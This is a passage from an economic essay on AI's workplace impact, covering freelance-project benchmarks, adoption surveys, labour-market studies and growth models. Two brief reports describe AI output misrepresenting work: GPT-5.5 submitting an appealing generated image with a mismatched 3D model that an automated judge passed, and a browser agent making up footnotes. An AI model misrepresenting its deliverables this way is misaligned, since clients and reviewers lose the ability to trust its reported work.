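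Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better conditions for the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work. The spending limit per project had risen from $30 to $150 for Fable 5. The newer models are also clearly better, because Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 under similar conditions, though with three times the budget. With 240 projects, sampling error alone gives a range of about 12 to 21% for Fable 5's success rate.

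At this success rate, a client who spent the full $150 on every project would pay about $950 for each usable result, more than the average freelancer's price. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but somebody still has to find the usable results, and an automated judge cannot yet do that reliably. The Center for AI Safety's judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to view the 3D model in the right program to notice the mismatch.

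Progress may be steadier on text-based work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on over 6,000 job tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in particular groups of tasks. They included only text-based tasks that language models can address, so their results don't rule out sudden gains in other work, such as 3D design.

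### From one assignment to a working week

The formula for trying the AI first gives a rough estimate of the time that could be saved at these scores. If it takes an hour to check a seven-hour GDPval assignment, a model that succeeds 84.9% of the time cuts the average to 2.1 hours, a saving of about 71%. If it takes two hours to check a freelance project, a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time cuts the average from 28.9 hours to 26.3, a saving of 9%. At the launch score of 2.5%, trying the model first would have made these projects take 4% longer. These figures assume that the checker always recognises bad work and must start from scratch when an attempt fails.

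Even a large saving on one task becomes much smaller when it is spread over a whole job. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-hour week writing reports spends ten hours on them. A tool that cuts this by 40% saves four hours, or 10% of the week:

$$0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.10$$

If checking and correcting the reports takes an hour and a half, the net saving is two and a half hours, or about 6% of the week. Noy and Zhang's 40% time saving already includes whatever checking their participants did, but they had less reason to be careful than an employee whose client will rely on the report. Even a tool that wrote every report instantly and without errors would free only 25% of the week.

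Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) randomly chose some of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies to get access to an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The researchers did not detect any change in the amount or kind of other work people did.

Jobs can also change as parts of them get faster. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes trying to hand three of his tasks to AI. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but its results were wrong. Another Claude model wrote an article that still had too many errors after two rounds of comments. ChatGPT's browser agent copied most of an article onto a publishing site and then made up the footnotes. He gave AI an even chance of managing each task by dates between late 2027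 and early 2029, but expected to keep his job for some years after that. If AI prepared better podcast questions than he did, for example, he would spend more effort on good follow-up questions during the recording.

### What stays fixed in a trial

Random assignment can show that a tool caused a change in speed or quality for the people and tasks in the trial, but the trial usually leaves the organisation unchanged. In the customer-support study, agents kept the same job and handled the same kind of chats. A company designed around AI might let it answer routine questions by itself and employ a few specialists for the rest. That could save far more than 15% or drive customers away, and comparing agents with and without an assistant can't show which.

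Trials also miss products that nobody would have made without the tool. A shop that cannot afford an animated advertisement may order one if the price falls to $20. A trial that times professional animators would not count this gain, because it measures how quickly they do their existing work.

Like the experiments on political feeds, these trials can't measure changes that affect both the treatment and control groups, such as changes in prices or wages. If every support company gets 15% faster, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers. Employment would then depend, as it does for translators, on how much more support those customers buy. New support agents who quickly perform like experienced ones may earn more, or employers may stop paying extra for experience.

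## Adoption, employment and productivity data

Workplace trials of AI usually leave the organisation as it was. American factories also changed little when they first installed electric motors, and most of the gains from electricity came decades later, when owners built new factories around it. Because of this history, many people who accept that AI models are capable still argue that the deployment lag, the time between a system being able to do a task and its wide use, will spread any transformation over decades.

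### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The motors' share reached about 25% in 1909, based on horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. It was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

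In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts. When owners first bought electric motors, they used each one to turn a shaft for a group of machines. This left the layout unchanged, so the gains were small, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked.

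The larger gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use light single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the others. Electricity also became much cheaper from about 1914. In the three decades before the First World War ended, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5 percentage points a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

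David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity gain to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labour efficiently. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electric motors, and the same delay shouldn't be assumed for every technology. In a later essay, *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) still expected such transitions to take decades, and warned that nothing guarantees a gain at the end.

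### From a new method to reorganised work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades, because each of four stages takes time:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
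2. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that writes code.
3. Some people and firms start using the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
4. Organisations, habits and laws change to take full advantage. The example in Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* is extreme personalization.

A good method can fail at the second stage. The health-records company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected in the tests were ones doctors already knew about. Where mistakes can do serious harm, users may also prefer methods they understand. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people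 by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques.

The fourth stage is slow because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and firms often have to work out for themselves what to change. Unlike the electric motor, AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the code that connects a model to a company's records. New firms also have no old plant to scrap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app, but they deny that this holds for applications with serious consequences. Weather services, which adopted neural forecasts in about two years, are a partial counterexample. They could test the new forecasts safely beside the old ones, which a hospital or a taxi company often can't do, so it makes more sense to expect different lags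 in different fields than a single lag for AI.

### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganising work also costs money before it pays. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this can make a useful technology look harmful at first. Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever part of output growth is left after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital:

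$$g_A = g_Y - s_N g_N - s_K g_K$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_N$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of output, labour and capital, and $s_N$ and $s_K$ are the income shares of labour and capital.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells goods worth 100 units a year. It then assigns ten employees to redesign its procedures around AI and train their colleagues. Sales fall to 90 with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the new procedures and training also have value. The next year all 100 employees return to their usual work, and sales reach 108. Measured productivity rises by 20%, but the firm is only 8% better off than at the start. The dip followed by the overshoot gives the J-curve its name.

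Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than the firm spends on computers, they attribute the excess to investments such as training and new procedures. With this adjustment for hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. The method is less reliable during an investment boom because it can't distinguish overpriced shares from hidden capital.

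The J-curve is also hard to test early on, because spending on a reorganisation lowers measured productivity whether or not the reorganisation is useful. The J-curve can explain why gains are missing, but it isn't evidence that they are coming. Guesses about the timing vary. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026), the founder of an AI company, expects a lag of five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers.

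### How many firms use AI

The best regular data come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The survey used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3%. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, so the two series can't be joined.

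Under the broader question, the share was between 17% and 20% from December to early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and it had reached 24.6% by 4 October. The question changed again when an executive order made the Bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", followed by a note giving the old name, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In the next results, 24.2% answered yes, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The new name is a plausible cause of that increase, but nobody has confirmed it.

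Other sources give much higher figures. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports an index from Ramp, a payments company, based on what firms spend. Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) surveyed Texas executives, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of owners who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. The Census figure for all firms is from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the official series.

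| Who was counted | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US firms with employees | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Firms in Ramp's index that paid for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| 313 Texas firms | May 2026 | About 67% | Dallas Fed |
| Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
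| 2,473 owners from one training programme | August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

The Census Bureau's figure is low partly because it counts a three-person café the same as a bank. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. The other samples over-represent firms that are likely to use AI or to answer questions about it. Employees may also use chatbots without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

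Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are rarer still. Stanford University's AI Index found that the share using them in 2025 was below 10% for almost every business function, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that 18% used agents in the Goldman Sachs survey of August 2026.

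### Has AI spread faster than electricity or computers?

Generative AI has spread very fast, measured by the number of people who have tried it. About 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market product. The personal computer had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, and that someone who bought one may have used it far more than a person who occasionally opens a free chatbot. Generative AI was in use for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, and they think it may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

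A year later the figure was 5.7%, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cited by The National. This is the figure most comparable to those for electricity, which also measure how much work the technology did. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power about 17 years after Edison's power station opened, while people were using AI in more than 5% of working hours less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But the comparison makes AI's adoption look faster than it was, because people already had the phones and computers they needed to use it, and an hour counts even if AI contributed very little to the work. It also starts with ChatGPT, although neural networks had been in commercial use for years.

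AI's early growth is a poor guide to how long the rest of its adoption will take. The St. Louis researchers estimate that the share of working hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% nine months later. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage, it will reach half of all working hours in about five years. If it grows by the same number of percentage points instead, that will take about 21 years, close to the 20 years electricity took to go from 5% to 50% in factories. The evidence so far suggests that AI has started faster than electricity did, but widespread, intensive use could still take about as long.

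### The falling price of a fixed ability

Cheaper electricity helped factories convert, and the price of AI is falling quickly. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on the MMLU test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that prices for various fixed levels of performance were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It later estimated that the cost of a given ability was falling only five- to tenfold a year.

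The estimates differ so much because each depends on the test, the level of performance and the period covered. The price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of an answer, since reasoning models generate many more tokens for each one.

Even a tenfold fall in model prices may not matter much to an employer whose main expense is checking the output. If the model costs $2 per task and an employee spends $30 worth of time checking the result, the cut lowers the total by about 6%, from $32 to $30.20. Cheaper models make a much bigger difference when nobody has to check the output, or when an agent runs for hours.

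### Young workers and the Danish registers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, provides the best-known evidence of job losses. It uses records covering millions of workers from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were mainly in occupations where people used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. In August 2026 the researchers put the gap at 19%, in an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

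The main criticism is about timing, because American interest rates began to rise in March 2022 and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic were cutting back before ChatGPT was widely used. The Stanford researchers answered part of this by comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a general hiring freeze at one company can't explain the gap. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs. But their comparison doesn't control for other shocks that hit a firm's junior analysts harder than its receptionists. AI probably contributed to the gap, but the data don't show how much.

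Another criticism is that national figures show no such disruption. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in America had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true. If people aged 22 to 25 hold about 8% of all jobs and a fifth of those are in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall amounts to 0.3% of national employment:

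$$0.08 \times 0.20 \times 0.19 \approx 0.003$$

A change of that size is easy to miss in a national survey, but very noticeable to people looking for their first job.

Danish data allow a more direct test, because researchers can link surveys about AI to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged their use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

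Users saved about 3% of their working time, far less than in most of the randomized trials, and only 3 to 7% of that gain showed up as higher pay. These findings are strong evidence that chatbots had changed little for most people who already had jobs in Denmark by the end of 2024. They are weaker evidence against the Stanford result, because a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't reduce the pay or hours of its current staff. The data also end before capable agents were available.

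Few employers have reported cutting jobs because of AI so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that AI had reduced employment in 2% of firms. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6% of firms using AI had reduced staff because of it and 5% had added positions. But firms that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs. If that relationship is causal, job cuts may be rare because most firms still make limited use of AI.

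### The forecast about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The prediction had good technical grounds. In 2017 a Stanford network called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a small panel of radiologists.

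By September 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but demand for radiologists was still growing. Deena Mousa reported that month in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay had risen to $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Many of the models detect one condition in one type of scan, and a model may do worse outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Insurers and regulators also usually expect a doctor to take responsibility for the result.

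According to one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spend 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and teaching. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. If a hospital achieved the same reduction for every kind of scan, it would save about 16% of its radiologists' time, and a 19% increase in their total work would use that up. Cheaper and faster readings make such an increase more likely, because doctors order more scans.

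Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast failed mainly because he treated one task as the whole job, and people who predict office job losses from models' test scores risk the same mistake.

### More code, and slightly better productivity figures

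Software should show the effects of AI early, because programmers adopted it quickly and can publish a program without buying new equipment. In research that MIT's business school described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no matching increase.

A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the other steps, such as deciding what to build, testing and review, are bottleneck tasks that take as long as before. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast then cuts the total work to 77% of its previous level, which allows 30% more releases. The missing downloads are more worrying because they suggest that some of the extra software wasn't worth much to anybody, although a free program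 that serves ten people well would hardly show up in such data.

National figures are less informative. American output per hour grew by between 2 and 3% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that these numbers were beginning to reflect the benefits of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for 2024 imply that people save about a quarter of the time they spend using AI. Applied to the 5.7% of working hours in which they use it, that saving raises productivity by 1.4% in total. AI could therefore plausibly explain roughly half a percentage point of growth a year since ChatGPT appeared.

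So AI might account for about half of the acceleration if people turned all the time they saved into useful output. They probably didn't. Nine out of ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Such effects are much harder for firms to predict than their own use of AI, which they have lately forecast well over shorter periods. TechInformed reports a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by then.

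### How large is the capability overhang?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thinks current systems have a large capability overhang, meaning abilities that are not yet being used. In *The Overhang* (2026), he argues that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". He had one model turn a text adventure from 1977 into a playable 3D game. Another reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos and photographs, placing about 5,000 identified books on its shelves. He estimates that either project would have taken people weeks.

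In May 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken claimed that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work. Their claim is weaker than Mollick's because it allows developers to keep training models on new data. Bricken expected this automation within about five years because the work is so valuable and data about it are fairly easy to collect.

Dwarkesh Patel objects to such claims because models lack continual learning. He compares working with them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play one note, sending the student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. A beginner could not play well at the first attempt, however good the instructions were. A human employee becomes valuable over months by learning what the boss likes and which mistakes to avoid.

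Shallow use is consistent with both accounts. Firms that use AI in three functions or fewer may be underusing a powerful tool, or they may already use it wherever it works for them. Mollick's examples show that the models can do impressive things with an expert in charge, but he chose the projects himself, and a mistake such as putting a book on the wrong shelf would not have lost anyone money. As Patel would expect, 66% of firms with AI use it only to assist with tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* links broad use to better commercial results, which supports Mollick's account, though successful firms may just have more money to spend on AI.

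The Stanford results suggest a compromise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen propose that AI replaces the knowledge people get from books and courses more easily than the knowledge they pick up at work, which would explain why the youngest workers lost the most. If so, Patel is right about experienced staff, but a model that can't learn on the job can still take over much of what a beginner does. That would also be a serious problem for employers, who need beginners to become their experienced staff.

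A long halt in AI development would be the best test of the overhang. The National argues that companies would have an enormous backlog of valuable uses to work through even if progress paused tomorrow. If so, productivity and the working hours spent using AI should keep rising for years after the last new model, whereas if Patel is right, they should level off fairly soon. The training pauses of 2026 were much too short to settle this. Because better models kept appearing, the rise in the Census figures could be due to those models or to firms slowly learning to use AI. In Ramp's data, business spending on Anthropic's products spread much faster from early 2026, when its coding agents were improving quickly, which is a small hint that new abilities attract customers whom the old ones hadn't.

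The amount of change also depends on how much time AI saves in each hour of use. In the 1920s, output in the American private economy grew about 22% more than the labour and capital that produced it, and electricity was only part of the reason. If AI keeps saving a quarter of each hour in which it is used, people would have to use it in about 72% of their working hours to raise output per hour by 22%. If reorganising work doubled the saving to half, 36% of hours would be enough. Mollick's position depends on firms finding that larger saving with the models they already have, while Patel expects most of it to come only with models that learn.

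## Economic models of partial automation

A rough estimate of how much AI could raise output is the share of work done with AI multiplied by the saving on that work. Economists apply a similar method to a whole economy by dividing all work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying bricks, and estimating how many of those tasks AI will make cheaper and by how much.

Many economic models of partial automation use a shortcut called Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, when a task gets cheaper, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by the task's share of spending in the economy multiplied by the percentage saving. In the same way, if a bakery spends 5% of its costs on slicing bread and slicing becomes 20% cheaper, its total costs fall by 1%.

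### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It covers ten years and multiplies four numbers:

- AI could affect about 20% of work.
- Firms could profitably use it for 23% of that.
- It would save an average of 27% of the labour cost of those tasks.
- Labour makes up about 53% of what the tasks cost.

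$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.53 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu first estimated a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, then lowered it to 0.53% because the early trials had tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Output should rise a little more than productivity, since firms would also invest in more equipment. Mint's *What if AI made the world’s economic growth explode?* puts his estimate of output growth at no more than 1 to 2% over ten years.

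| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 54% instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| AI affects 50% of work instead of 20% | 1.6% |
| AI is profitable for all the affected work instead of 23% | 2.9% |
| All three changes | 14% |

Even if AI saved the entire labour cost of the tasks it took over, the gain would be only 2.4%. The estimate is small mainly because the first two numbers together limit AI to 4.6% of work. The 23% is the less reliable of the two. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared the cost of building a system for each visual task with the wages it would save. A general language model can do many tasks without separate development, so the figure may be much too low for office work. Mint also points out that the estimate rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was less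 capable.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. When a large part of the work becomes almost free, the gain depends mostly on the tasks that still need people.

Suppose 100 workers make a product that requires 100 tasks in fixed proportions, with one worker on each. AI then does 50 of the tasks at no cost. If the 50 freed workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers, and output doubles. If they can't do the remaining tasks, output stays the same and the firm simply employs fewer people. When a share $f$ of the work becomes costless and everyone moves, output is multiplied by at most

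$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

The limit is therefore twofold when 50% of the work is automated, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Automating the first 10% adds only 11%. This is the simplest explanation of why Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt could expect such non-linear returns between 90% and 100% automation. As long as bottleneck tasks remain, automating one frees its workers to do the others, and there are fewer of those each time.

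Fixed proportions are the strictest case. In practice, people can use more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. Economists measure how readily they do this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is 0 for fixed proportions, and for values below 1 the limit becomes $(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$.

| Work made costless | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× | 1.15× | 1.23× |
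| 50% | 2× | 2.5× | 4× |
| 90% | 10× | 22× | 100× |
| 99% | 100× | 460× | 10,000× |

If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no limit. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates on both sides of 1 and uses 0.5. The larger numbers in the table shouldn't be taken literally, because machines also need chips, electricity and materials.

Economists disagree about which tasks will remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people's capacity to check what AI has done will limit growth. The book publisher faced this problem with machine translation. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, pointed to services that customers value partly because a person provides them. Patel asked whether such services could ever be a large part of the economy.

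The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article from Oxford, argues that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality. It says that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. Even that assumes customers want twice as much from those industries. If people wanted everything in fixed proportions, the same improvement would free a tenth of all workers and raise output by 11%. But AI can also do office work in hospitals and building firms. Korinek and colleagues count 62% of American workers as cognitive workers, those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, so the maximum gain in output is probably higher than the article's 20%.

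### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

In a paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In all three, AI changes only cognitive work. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
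| Share of those done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The third row is the product of the two above it. For mid-2026, the researchers estimate 14% × 10%, or 1.4% of all tasks. That share would have to grow about threefold in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario and twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

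In the extreme scenario, productivity rises by 13% but output rises by 32%. Much of the difference comes from capital such as data centres, which ends up 56% above its path without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. They admit that this increase in capital is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, but argue that computing equipment is quick to build and can attract investment worldwide. If power or chips run short, output will rise less and owners of scarce equipment will take more of the gain.

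Workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario. Labour gets 45% of an economy that is 32% larger than it would be without AI, which is about the same amount as 60% of the smaller economy. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than without AI, and wages in other jobs are 33.6% higher because those workers are now relatively scarce.

According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei has predicted American growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Elon Musk expects more than 4% as early as next year. In this model, growth as fast as Amodei predicts requires inputs close to the extreme ones. The median answers in an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults were close to the substantial scenario, though about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it.

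Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 were more cautious, expecting growth of only a few per cent a year even if AI advanced rapidly. Since the question assumed capable AI, their caution must come mainly from concerns about adoption and bottlenecks.

### When machines can replace workers in general

Korinek also co-wrote a review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), that allows for much larger effects. The review examines whether capital can substitute for labour across the whole economy. Capital now does so only to a limited degree, and extra machines are worth little without people to work with them. Growth therefore depends on technology that makes workers more productive, which has improved by about 2% a year in rich countries.

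If machines could do everything workers do, output would be

$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, and $A$ and $B$ are how much a unit of each produces. Machines could then make more machines. Suppose each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, owners reinvest 30% of it, and 5% of the capital wears out. Capital grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year, without any new invention. If engineers also keep raising $A$, growth speeds up. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages themselves may rise or fall.

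Land and natural resources could limit growth from automation, since machines can't make more of them, but Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5% of income. In a model with a fixed factor, the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to factors that can't accumulate. Today that share is about 67%, most of it labour's, so technology that improves by 1% a year supports growth of 1.5% a year. If capital replaced labour and only land's 5% remained, the same progress would support growth of 20% a year.

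The effect of automating research alone is less certain in their review. It could speed up growth if many automated researchers can usefully work in parallel, but growth could stay limited if discoveries remain hard to find. Korinek and colleagues found that even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take decades to build up. But their model leaves out the possibility that better AI helps to automate further tasks, so the effect could be larger.

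Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment, automation and economic output affect each other. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, with more digital workers for each one. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips. Users can change the model's assumptions about how well AI and human work substitute for each other, how fast factories can expand and how much compute full automation needs.

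| Model | Substitution | Investment | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Hardly matters, because changes are small | A modest increase in equipment | Left out |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 between tasks; only cognitive work changes | Responds strongly to higher returns | Included, with little effect by 2030 |
| Trammell and Korinek | Capital can replace labour throughout the economy | Owners keep reinvesting, so machines multiply | Examined alone and together with production |
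| *GATE* | Users choose | A planner chooses the best level, with costs for expanding quickly | Research improves chips and algorithms |

*GATE* is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but it builds in much of what people disagree about. Epoch AI treats progress as the result of effective compute and leaves out shortages of data. If compute alone can't teach models to handle the last tasks, the simulation will show full automation even though bottlenecks would remain. The standard version also assumes a planner who knows exactly how investment will pay off. Real investors don't know this and may stop too early. An optional version adds this uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to slow investment.

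### From capable agents to capable firms

All these models treat tasks separately. In the Google DeepMind essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that transformation also depends on how well AI agents work together. Their formal model, *Organizing Intelligence*, separates competence, which raises a firm's output per worker at any size, from coordination, which determines how large a firm can usefully become.

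In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A product needs both skills, so a firm of six coders has a competence of only 1.8 and produces 5.0 units per person. A firm of three coders and three writers has a competence of 5 and produces 13.8 units per person. An AI agent with a competence of 3 would outperform any of these people working alone, but not the mixed team.

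Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members spend more time keeping one another informed. In the example, the best size is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

where $c$ is the average ability to coordinate. The human specialists have $c = 0.75$, so their best firm has six people. At 0.95 the best size would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. If $c$ reaches 1, a larger firm is always more productive per worker, and one giant firm of AI agents may suddenly displace many smaller ones.

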